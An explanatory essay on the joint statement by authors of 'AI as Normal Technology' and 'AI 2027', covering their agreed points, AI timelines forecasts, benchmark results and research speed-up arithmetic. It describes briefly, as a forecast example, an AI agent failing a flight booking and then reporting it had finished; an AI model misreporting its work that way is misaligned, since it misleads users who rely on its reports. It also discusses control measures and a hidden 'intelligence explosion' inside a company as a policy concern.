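# What the authors of "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027" agree on, and where they part on policy

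## Who are the two groups, and how did they come to write a joint statement?

In April 2025, two long texts about the future of artificial intelligence came out within two weeks of each other. *AI 2027* described a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and surpass human abilities within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology* argued that AI is a powerful tool, that people can stay in control of it, and that its effects will build up over decades, as those of electricity did. Both found far more readers than their authors expected, and the public soon came to see the two groups as opponents, with one predicting fast change and the other slow.

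On 12 November 2025, the magazine *Asterisk* published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by members of both groups (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It lists eleven points on which they agree. Five concern what AI will probably do over the next few years, and six concern what companies and governments should do about it. The signatories say they still disagree "wildly" about the long run.

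### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It is a forecast written as a story with two endings, a "race" that goes badly and a more hopeful "slowdown". Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, the small research group behind it. He had worked on forecasting at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and quit in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. Eli Lifland is a forecaster who has won forecasting competitions, Thomas Larsen is a former safety researcher who founded an AI policy organisation, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a doctor and widely read blogger, volunteered to rewrite the group's material to make it enjoyable to read. Their central claim is that superhuman AI will change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did.

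Everything in the story depends on AI research itself. At a fictional company, OpenBrain, AI systems first automate the coding. That speeds up research until the company has systems that can do all of the research, and those systems then produce superintelligence, by which Kokotajlo means AI that is better than the best humans at every important cognitive task. The name for this loop is recursive self-improvement: AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better still. In Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025), a podcast debate with Narayanan, Kokotajlo put the gain in research speed at about 25-fold once AI slightly exceeds the best human researchers. (He also described the calculation as hasty.)

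Outsiders would see little of this at first. Kokotajlo said in the same debate that the scenario's economy looks basically the same in 2027 as in 2025, because the fast progress happens inside the companies. The new factories and robots arrive in 2028. Governments cut regulations and set up special economic zones to allow them, because the United States and China each fear losing to the other.

The group's single most likely year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across the board) was 2027, though their median dates were somewhat later. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the interviewer suggested that the overall trajectory was a serious forecast, but that many of the very concrete details were unlikely, as any concrete details would be. Lifland thought that was about right, and said the group had tried to write down what it thought most likely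 on the most important points.

### AI as Normal Technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published on 15 April 2025. Narayanan is a professor who directs the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, and Kapoor was then a doctoral student. They were already known for *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter sceptical of claims about AI. The word "normal" misleads people who read only the title, because the essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so its claim is compatible with AI having very large effects. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that will act on its own. They offer their thesis as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should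 treat it.

*AI as Normal Technology* describes more steps between an advance in AI and its effects on the world than *AI 2027* does, and most of them take place outside AI companies. Somebody invents a new method, such as the large language model, and somebody else has to build products on it. Users then have to learn what the products are good for. Finally, businesses, laws and habits have to change, which takes longest. Each step has its own speed limits, so a jump in what AI can do in the laboratory does not produce a matching jump in its effects on the world. In this debate, "diffusion" means the spread of a technology into use across the economy, as distinct from its invention or release.

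On the Bankless podcast, Narayanan cited an Air Canada customer service chatbot that gave a customer wrong information. The customer lost money, and the airline had to compensate them. If a company can be held liable for a bot that only answers questions, he argued, companies will not hand serious work to AI until they have worked out how to supervise it. This argument is strongest for hospitals, airlines and law firms, and much weaker for an AI company using its own models for its own research, which is the setting of *AI 2027*.

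Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis in September 2025 in their newsletter, by then renamed AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. They concluded that institutions can step in at many points and that the speed of laboratory progress matters less than most people think. In policy they favour resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm, adapt and recover, and they oppose attempts to keep powerful AI from spreading.

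### From debates to a draft

Kokotajlo and Narayanan had talked in public before either text was published. In November 2024 they appeared on Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, a podcast whose hosts wanted to find common ground between people who disagree. The two did not agree on when AGI would arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027, while Narayanan gave at most a 1 percent chance by about 2030.

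Then the host asked about policy. Narayanan guessed that they might agree more easily on policy than on the facts. Kokotajlo called this a bold claim, given how much they disagreed about how large AI's effects would be. He tested it by proposing laws that would require companies to keep the public and the government informed about their progress towards AGI. Narayanan strongly supported the idea.

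The two were also closer than expected on alignment and control. Alignment means training an AI system to behave in line with people's values and expectations. Control means external limits and checks, such as monitoring and restricted permissions, meant to work even if that training fails. Narayanan's view, as the host summed it up, was that people cannot see into one another's heads either, so they lock their doors. He said that if safety ever depends on alignment, "we've already lost". Kokotajlo liked that idea, and wondered aloud whether two years at OpenAI had lowered his standards. A year later, the joint statement included a version of it.

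Debates became more frequent after the two texts appeared. In *AI as Transformative or Normal Technology*, MacKenzie announced one between Lifland and Kapoor for 6 May 2025, hosted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Kokotajlo and Narayanan debated on Bankless in June. Narayanan said the world of 2027 would look more or less like the world of 2025, apparently expecting Kokotajlo to disagree, but Kokotajlo said he thought so too. Both also said when they would give up. Kokotajlo said he would probably retire once companies had built an army of superintelligences and were using it to lobby the government. Narayanan said he would retire sooner, once national policy revolved around a race to AGI.

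In July 2025 Scott Alexander answered the Princeton essay for the AI Futures Project in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which is mostly an attack. He disputes six theses, including the claims that advanced AI will diffuse slowly and that control without alignment is enough, and he names recursive self-improvement as the biggest disagreement. Near the end, though, he calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". The percentages are a friendly gesture rather than a measurement, but he backs them with a list of policies that both groups want: transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting, and international cooperation. The joint statement has counterparts to the first three but no separate point on international cooperation. Alexander also expected the alliance to strain over measures against extreme risks that have real downsides,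 which he wants policymakers to weigh as though this might be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not write a point-by-point rebuttal because they felt that Alexander had mostly talked past them and that they would do the same to him. In their experience, moderated conversations worked better, and they had taken part in eight to ten over the past year.

A closed-door workshop that same July mattered more than the essays. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held it to discuss how far AI could come to automate AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) write in CSET's own report, *When AI Builds AI*, that it lasted a day and a half and that participants came from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Larsen, who co-authored the report, attended, as did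 Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who works on the security of machine learning. According to a footnote in the joint statement, the participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to everyone's surprise, found none.

In CSET's rather different account of the same workshop, Toner and colleagues report that participants with strong views fell into two clusters. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, as in *AI 2027*, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier, as in *AI as Normal Technology*. They also doubt that new evidence will resolve the disagreement in advance, since each cluster has ways of explaining away evidence that doesn't fit its view. The two accounts are compatible because the footnote is about the next few years, while the clusters disagree about how advanced AI will eventually become.

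The workshop produced less on policy. Participants generally supported more transparency and broadly agreed that an extreme acceleration was possible and worth preparing for, but they did not settle on strong recommendations. So the workshop probably shaped the forecasting half of the joint statement more than the policy half, much of which Kokotajlo, Narayanan and Alexander had already sketched elsewhere.

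By September the document was under way, and Narayanan and Kapoor announced it in their newsletter, thanking Carlini for organising it. They also warned against looking for a position halfway between the two texts. They argued that each text is a coherent account of how technology changes society, and that anyone who mixes pieces of both risks contradicting themselves. They cared more about common ground in policy "despite differences in beliefs" than about agreement on beliefs, because they thought even the easy measures would be very hard to achieve. If the two sides together could not get those, they reasoned, there was little hope for the far more radical measures wanted by people worried about imminent superintelligence.

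### Who signed

Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft, drawing on his conversations with the others at CSET, at a conference called the Curve, and elsewhere. The others then rewrote and edited it several times, until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The byline lists Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen but not Carlini, even though the attribution note refers to the five as "the other authors", which suggests that he was an author too.

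Alexander and Dean also did not sign the joint statement, and Kapoor and colleagues do not explain why. When the statement refers to the people behind *AI 2027*, it means only Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, so "we all agree" covers three of the five people who wrote *AI 2027* and both of the people who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. Alexander's July reply suggests that he would have accepted most of the statement's policy half.

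Kapoor and Kokotajlo continued to disagree after signing the joint statement. In June 2026 they were back on stage for *Differing Visions of an A.I. Future*, a live recording of the podcast Hard Fork. Kapoor expected AI to spread like other technologies, while Kokotajlo expected an unprecedented acceleration soon.

### The eleven points

Several of the points depend on the term "strong AGI", which the signatories defined themselves because people use "AGI" for so many different things. They describe it as "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that learn, adapt, act on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper. A system that solves famous problems in mathematics but cannot do an ordinary office job from start to finish would not qualify.

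On what to expect, the signatories agree that:

1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology.
2. Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived, and came into use, in the near future.
3. AI systems will probably soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests by which researchers measure progress.
4. AI may still regularly fail at everyday tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
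5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.

On what to do, they agree that:

6. Alignment is an unsolved problem that deserves research, and nobody should rely on it as the last or only defence.
7. Current AI systems must not make important decisions or run critical systems on their own.
8. Developers should be open about their safety measures, independent auditors should check their systems, and whistleblowers and outside researchers should have protection.
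9. Governments need the expertise to follow what is happening in the AI industry.
10. The diffusion of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. A secret intelligence explosion, meaning a very rapid rise in capability driven by recursive self-improvement and hidden inside a company, would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

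## What do both groups expect AI to be able to do by 2029, and how has that held up?

Points 3 and 4 of the joint statement contain five claims about the next few years that are specific enough to check against events. AI may match or beat experts on the best-known benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. In early 2029, it will still be unable to discover new science on its own. At the end of 2029, it may still fail at errands such as booking a flight and be unfit for work where a bad mistake is unacceptable. Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.

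By December 2026, thirteen months after the statement, AI had already made major discoveries in mathematics. Kokotajlo and Lifland had also made their forecasts so much earlier that they could hardly sign the sentence about strong AGI again. The other three claims have held up better, partly because so little could make them wrong.

### What the word "possible" commits anyone to

Kapoor and colleagues forecast that strong AGI will "probably not arrive before 2029". All five put the chance below one half, so its arrival in 2027 would count against their forecast. They wrote only that none of them "would be that surprised" if AI still could not reliably book a flight. They called it "possible" that AI will be unusable in high-assurance settings even in 2029, and also "possible" that it will beat experts on every benchmark on their list by 2027 or 2028.

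Two people can agree that an event is possible when one gives it a 5 percent chance and the other 95 percent, and neither will have to admit a mistake whatever happens. Agreement of this kind mostly shows that neither group is certain. Narayanan and Kapoor do not dismiss superhuman test scores, and the AI 2027 authors do not take reliable AI assistants for granted. That is worth knowing because the public saw the two groups as opposites, but it gives a government little idea of what to prepare for.

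Even "probably not" can hide a large disagreement. Suppose one forecaster gives strong AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving before 2029 and another gives it 2 percent. Both will say "probably not". Now suppose a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $10 billion of harm if strong AGI came before 2029, and would be useless otherwise. By the first forecaster's numbers the preparations are worth $4 billion on average, so the government should buy them. By the second's they are worth $200 million, and it should keep its money. (If the preparations would prevent $100 billion of harm, both forecasters should want them.)

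The signatories may well have been about this far apart. The AI 2027 signatories agreed to the sentence "only barely", and Kokotajlo at the time gave even odds of AGI by 2030. A year earlier, Narayanan had put the chance of AGI by about 2030 at 1 percent at most.

### Benchmarks

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when AI systems do at least as well on it as human experts, because it then stops measuring progress. Kapoor and colleagues forecast that most existing benchmarks would be saturated within a few years. They also thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, leading 2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of these benchmarks are exams, such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has much harder questions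 written by specialists. Others test practical work, including fixing bugs in real software (SWE-Bench), operating a computer through typed commands (Terminal Bench), and doing machine-learning research and engineering (RE-Bench and MLE-Bench).

By their standard, a single AI system should be able to outscore the best human experts on any question from any of these tests, under the benchmark's own rules and without separate tuning for each test. The signatories thought this could happen even on ARC-AGI, including the third version, which launched only in March 2026. ARC-AGI is a series of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet devised to measure reasoning about problems a system has never seen.

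The signatories evidently regarded ARC-AGI as a hard case, so it is a good test of the claim. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a yearly competition on the puzzles, and in 2025 the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24.03 percent. In the results of 4 December 2026 it was 91.25 percent, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*, and four teams passed 85 percent. But people built those entries for the competition, so they do not meet the condition that one general system should do everything.

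OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, comes closer to meeting it. ARC-AGI-3 tests players on small interactive games without telling them the rules or the goal. Astra scored 62.7 percent on it in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For that score, the model was connected to the games through ARC Prize's standard software, or harness, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a different setup, a "provider adapter", the same model scored 99.9 percent, EconoTimes (2026) reported in October. Faisal reported that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100 percent with an adapter.

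Thirty-seven points is a large difference to come from a choice of software. OpenAI reported a similar jump with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available from move to move. The other condensed the older parts of a long session so that the model could keep going. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. If the provider adapter does no more than this, the higher score is the fairer measure of what Astra can do, and general-purpose AI has come close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3 within nine months of the benchmark's launch.

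Other forecasts from 2025 also underestimated the pace of AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had expected AI to reach 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but models reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Mostly only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected within six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

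The benchmark expectation looks sound, and if anything cautious. Read strictly, it could still fail, because it covers every task in every listed benchmark, and a few unsolved tasks would make it false. Neither group has much reason to withdraw it, since they never agreed on how much a high score shows about real jobs.

### New science

The expectation about science has held up worst. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that in early 2029 AI systems "will not be able to independently discover new science". By July 2026, OpenAI had mentioned in passing that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an open problem in graph theory. The conjecture states that if no single link in a network holds two parts together, there is a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice.

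Larger results followed. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem with a million-dollar reward. Live Science (2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. In November, it announced a proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and no fewer. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that decades of human work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37.

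Mathematicians had posed the problems and people at OpenAI chose which ones to try, but the model behind the October manuscripts had very little help after that. It received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. The Navier–Stokes result is a less clear example of independent discovery because credit for it is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen it. The dispute does not affect the other results. The expectation could still hold in mathematics only if an independent discovery required the AI to choose the question too, and few people apply that rule to human mathematicians.

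Results have begun to appear in physics too. Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new models had solved two open problems in black hole physics before it released them. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), one of the problems concerns the Hawking–Page transition, in which hot radiation gives way to a black hole.

A physicist or mathematician could do all of this work at a desk. Chemistry and biology need experiments, and Anthropic concedes, in an announcement Mowshowitz quotes, that speeding up laboratory research depends on AI being able to act in the physical world. The expectation is therefore more likely to hold in those fields, although Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than earlier Claude models did.

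Both groups expected too little of AI on this point. That is a little surprising for the AI 2027 authors, but in November 2025 they thought progress was running behind their scenario, so a statement about early 2029 must have seemed safe.

### Booking a flight to Paris

Kapoor and colleagues also forecast that AI will probably still fail regularly at everyday tasks that people find fairly simple, such as shopping online, filing taxes, scheduling meetings and booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They expect AI to score high on benchmark versions of these tasks but are much less sure that it will do well on the real ones.

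The signatories compare the AI with a human travel agent. A travel agent may put you on a morning flight when you would have preferred the evening, but will not send you to London by accident. An AI system might get stuck on the booking page for no apparent reason, fail to book anything, and then report that it had finished. The signatories attribute such failures to the "long tail" of errors, the many rare things that can go wrong, each of which needs handling. A system can therefore do well on average and still sometimes do far worse than any person would.

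This is difficult because even rare errors add up over many steps. If a booking takes 30 clicks and entries, and the system gets each one right 99 percent of the time but never notices a mistake, it will complete only about 74 percent of bookings correctly. At 99.9 percent per step, it will complete about 97 percent correctly, but a travel agent who got three trips in every hundred wrong would soon lose their customers. An AI that notices and fixes its own mistakes can do much better, so its success depends heavily on how well it checks its work.

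For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. The results were discouraging, as no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a weakness in systems that have to catch their own mistakes.

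Epoch's staff do expert research, which is much harder than buying a plane ticket, so the test cannot settle the question about flights. It does show that AI work can be good on average and still fall short of what an employer would accept.

Some evidence points the other way. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole freelance projects, and Mowshowitz singles out Fable 5.2's large gain on it as proof that the model can handle tasks that were previously impossible. He also cites Ethan Mollick, who calls the model "jagged AGI", meaning that it is very strong at some things and oddly weak at others. Mollick had asked it, among other things, to start a profitable business and to do original academic research.

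An assistant that forgets what it has already tried will get lost on an airline's website just as it does in ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, and OpenAI removed much of that problem with two settings. This can be read in favor of AI 2027, as a sign that embarrassing failures often have easy fixes. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that somebody had to find the fix, and that every hospital and airline will have its own version of the problem.

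The signatories' forecast runs to the end of 2029, and nothing has refuted it yet. The forecast that AI will keep failing at some simple tasks also still looks reasonable, although Fable 5.2's gains on freelance projects make it less certain than it was in 2025.

### High-assurance settings

Kapoor and colleagues agree that in 2029 AI may still be unusable in high-assurance settings, such as aircraft controls, where people must know in advance that a system will not fail badly. The AI 2027 authors think developers will plausibly fix the flaws that make it unusable there within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will likely take much longer.

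In contrast to these settings, the signatories expect AI to be reliable enough to be useful for work that a person can reasonably check. The mathematics of 2026 fits that distinction well. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026). That is a very good rate for research, and a wrong manuscript does little harm if somebody catches the mistake the next day. About 45 percent of the papers also came with Lean code that lets a computer check the proof (Xena Project, 2026), and when a proof passes, it hardly matters how often the model makes mistakes.

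When an AI system is controlling an aircraft in flight, no program can certify its next decision the way a proof checker certifies a theorem, and nobody can withdraw that decision a day later. A series of brilliant proofs is therefore weak evidence that AI is ready for such work, and this part of the statement is still nearly as credible as when it was written. But it claims only that something is possible, and the two groups could disagree widely about how likely it is.

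### Strong AGI before 2029

The forecasts about strong AGI have moved the most, first later and then much earlier. Kapoor and colleagues give the year by which each of the three *AI 2027* authors thought there was an even chance of strong AGI. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, those years were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen. By the joint statement in November, they were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date, but they do not expect strong AGI any time soon. They think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

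None of these medians is 2027, the group's most likely single year. The difference confused many readers, and Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note about it to the scenario in November 2025. The most likely year can come well before the median. For example, if a forecaster gives 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 10 percent to 2029, and spreads the other 55 percent thinly over the decades after that, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median, where the total reaches 50 percent, falls after 2029.

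In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had overstated the delay in its forecasts by comparing its old most likely year with its new median or its new model's output. Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved back from 2028 to December 2030.

The dates also refer to different milestones, and the AI Futures Project has added new ones over time. An AI company has an *automated coder* when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It has a *superhuman AI researcher* when it would rather rely on AI alone for research than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The most demanding of the three is *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The group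 treats this as AGI, and it is close to what the joint statement calls strong AGI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Medians: Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031, Larsen 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI, in the joint statement | Medians: Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland 2035, Larsen 2033 |
| January 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | Medians: Kokotajlo December 2030, Lifland January 2035 |
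| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50 percent before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors of the update: likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | Authors of the update: 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |

Even the dates in the first row are not strictly comparable. Kokotajlo's 2028 was his median for the "intelligence explosion" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and his group later listed it as a forecast for AGI. Lifland got 2031 by adding a year to his 2030 median for a superhuman coder.

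AI Futures Project attributes the shift towards later dates in 2025 to corrections to its forecasting model and evidence that AI was slowing some programmers down. Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the scenario's numbers in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that real progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's run from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent.

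By then the forecast dates were already getting earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for an automated coder more than a year earlier, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The big revision came on 10 November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. Their biggest reason was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up.

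They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions. Their methods give different dates. Most of the simple extrapolations land in the second half of 2027, but one, based on how much AI company staff say AI speeds up their work, gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they restrict it to futures that match METR's estimate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report below 4 percent, so its next date should have wide error bars in both directions.

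Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the revision goes in the right direction but a little too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also suspects that many people who moved their dates in November were catching up with evidence that had been available for months.

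In 2025 all five signed a statement that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the two groups no longer share that view. The most cautious author of the update gives AI that dominates top experts a 35 percent chance of arriving before 2028. To still believe the 2025 statement, that author would have to think that 2028 adds less than 15 percentage points, right after a year in which AI has probably taken over AI research. The new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, though Lifland and colleagues want such a slowdown. Someone who expects governments or companies to impose one could accept the new numbers and still doubt that strong AGI will arrive before 2029.

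Narayanan and Kapoor signed because they thought strong AGI was far off. In June 2026, Kapoor still expected AI to spread the way other technologies have.

The revision also bears on the agreement about flights. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks could certainly book a flight to Paris. An author who gives such AI a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028 can therefore give at most a 35 percent chance that the best AI will still get bookings wrong by then, and presumably a smaller chance that it will at the end of 2029. That author could still truthfully say they would not be that surprised if it did.

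## When would AI stop being a normal technology, and why do they disagree about getting there?

All five signatories agree that AI is a normal technology until somebody builds strong AGI, and that it would stop being one if strong AGI came into use within the next decade. Kapoor and colleagues write that the normal technology view would then have failed or would no longer be useful. The signatories disagree about whether strong AGI is likely to arrive that soon. The AI 2027 authors think it more likely than not, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not.

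### Before and after strong AGI

In the normal period, when AI takes over a task, the people who did it can usually move to another. Similarly, when AI takes over one part of AI research, some other part still limits the overall pace, so research speeds up, but not dramatically. AI stays mostly a tool that cannot work alone for long. Industries hand over tasks slowly, as they come to trust the systems and build new routines around them.

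The part about working alone is outdated, since the AI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 ran for 88 hours. The rest of the description depends more on people having other work to move to. Strong AGI would remove that option, because by definition it learns and adapts at least as well as top humans. If a translator lost her work to it and retrained as a project manager, it would have learned project management too, faster and more cheaply.

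In a footnote, the AI 2027 authors add that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI if there is a long transition between AI that matches top people at most jobs and AI that matches them at nearly all. Suppose AI could do 80 percent of office jobs for five years before it could do the rest. Strong AGI would not exist yet, but every displaced office worker would be competing for the remaining 20 percent of jobs, and few people would call that normal.

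The two groups also mean different things by strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as a joint property of a system and its environment. If a company had a system in 2028 that passed every laboratory test but that no hospital could use yet, the AI 2027 authors could say that strong AGI had arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor could disagree, because a system that can't do a hospital's work in a hospital doesn't match the people who can. They have also written in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people won't necessarily know whether somebody has built AGI, even after the fact.

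Point 2 covers only the next decade. If strong AGI came later and more gradually, Narayanan and Kapoor think their framework might remain helpful, though they consider the eventual outcome too far off to foresee or plan for.

### At least as big as the internet

Point 5 sets a minimum for AI's importance. The signatories use everyday examples, such as people who once phoned a travel agent and now go to the airline's website. They admit that asking them to be more precise would be like asking someone in 1990 how the internet would change society. The point would be hard to prove wrong, but it does exclude the view that AI will end up as a niche product, which both groups reject.

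Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to eventually automate most cognitive tasks, in the sense that the Industrial Revolution automated most physical ones. Machines now do far more physical work than people, yet people still have jobs. Once most cognitive tasks are automated, people's jobs would include controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they cite the economic historian Paul David, who observed that the benefits of electricity barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from electric power.

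AI 2027 agrees about the minimum but expects AI to exceed it almost immediately, when strong AGI becomes more important than any other technology ever developed.

### The arithmetic of partial automation

Both groups expect only a modest acceleration while AI does part of the research, and both rely on the same arithmetic. Computer engineers call it Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run if only some of it speeds up. If AI speeds up a share *f* of research work by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by:

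1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a project needs 100 days of work, done one step after another. If AI does half of the work ten times as fast, that half takes 5 days instead of 50, so the whole project takes 55 days and goes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI does 90 percent of the work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days and goes about 5.3 times as fast. It goes ten times as fast only if AI does all of the work.

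| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Better AI makes almost no difference in the top row but a very large one in the bottom row. Leaving the last 1 percent of the work to people hardly matters when AI is ten times as fast as they are, but it makes the whole project eleven times slower when AI is a thousand times as fast. An intelligence explosion therefore needs AI that does practically all of the research and does it far faster than people. The two groups disagree about this case.

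In *Takeoff Forecast*, the technical companion to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagine a superhuman coder, an AI that does all the coding in AI research better and far faster than the best human engineer. It would speed up coding about 100-fold but research only about fivefold, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to discuss the results and choose what to try next. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) start from the same 100-fold figure and write that the overall speed-up would be small if many stubborn bottlenecks remain.

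The overall speed-up depends on how much of the work is coding. By the formula, making coding a hundred times as fast makes research five times as fast if coding is about 81 percent of the work. This is a rough translation, since Kokotajlo and Lifland added up several kinds of savings. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, put coding and debugging at perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. At that share, the same speed-up in coding makes the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. But Narayanan was describing ordinary software jobs, in which engineers also find out what customers want and maintain what they deliver. AI researchers do less of that, so each figure could be right in its own setting.

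The AI 2027 authors later moved partway towards the lower figure. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than their earlier model had, in large part because they were less optimistic about speed-ups before that point. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues inferred that progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They found this alarmingly early, but the formula gives roughly the same speed-up when AI does half the work.

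### When AI does all of the research

Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier rises steeply after AI becomes a superhuman coder. It reaches 25 with a superhuman researcher, which can do the best human researcher's job, 250 with AI that is vastly better than the best human researcher, and 2,000 with superintelligence, which is vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task. They estimate that human researchers, without AI's help and with a fixed supply of computing power, would need about 4 years to get from the first stage to the second, another 19 to reach the third, and another 95 to reach superintelligence. These medians add up to 118 years, but in the forecast the same progress takes about one year.

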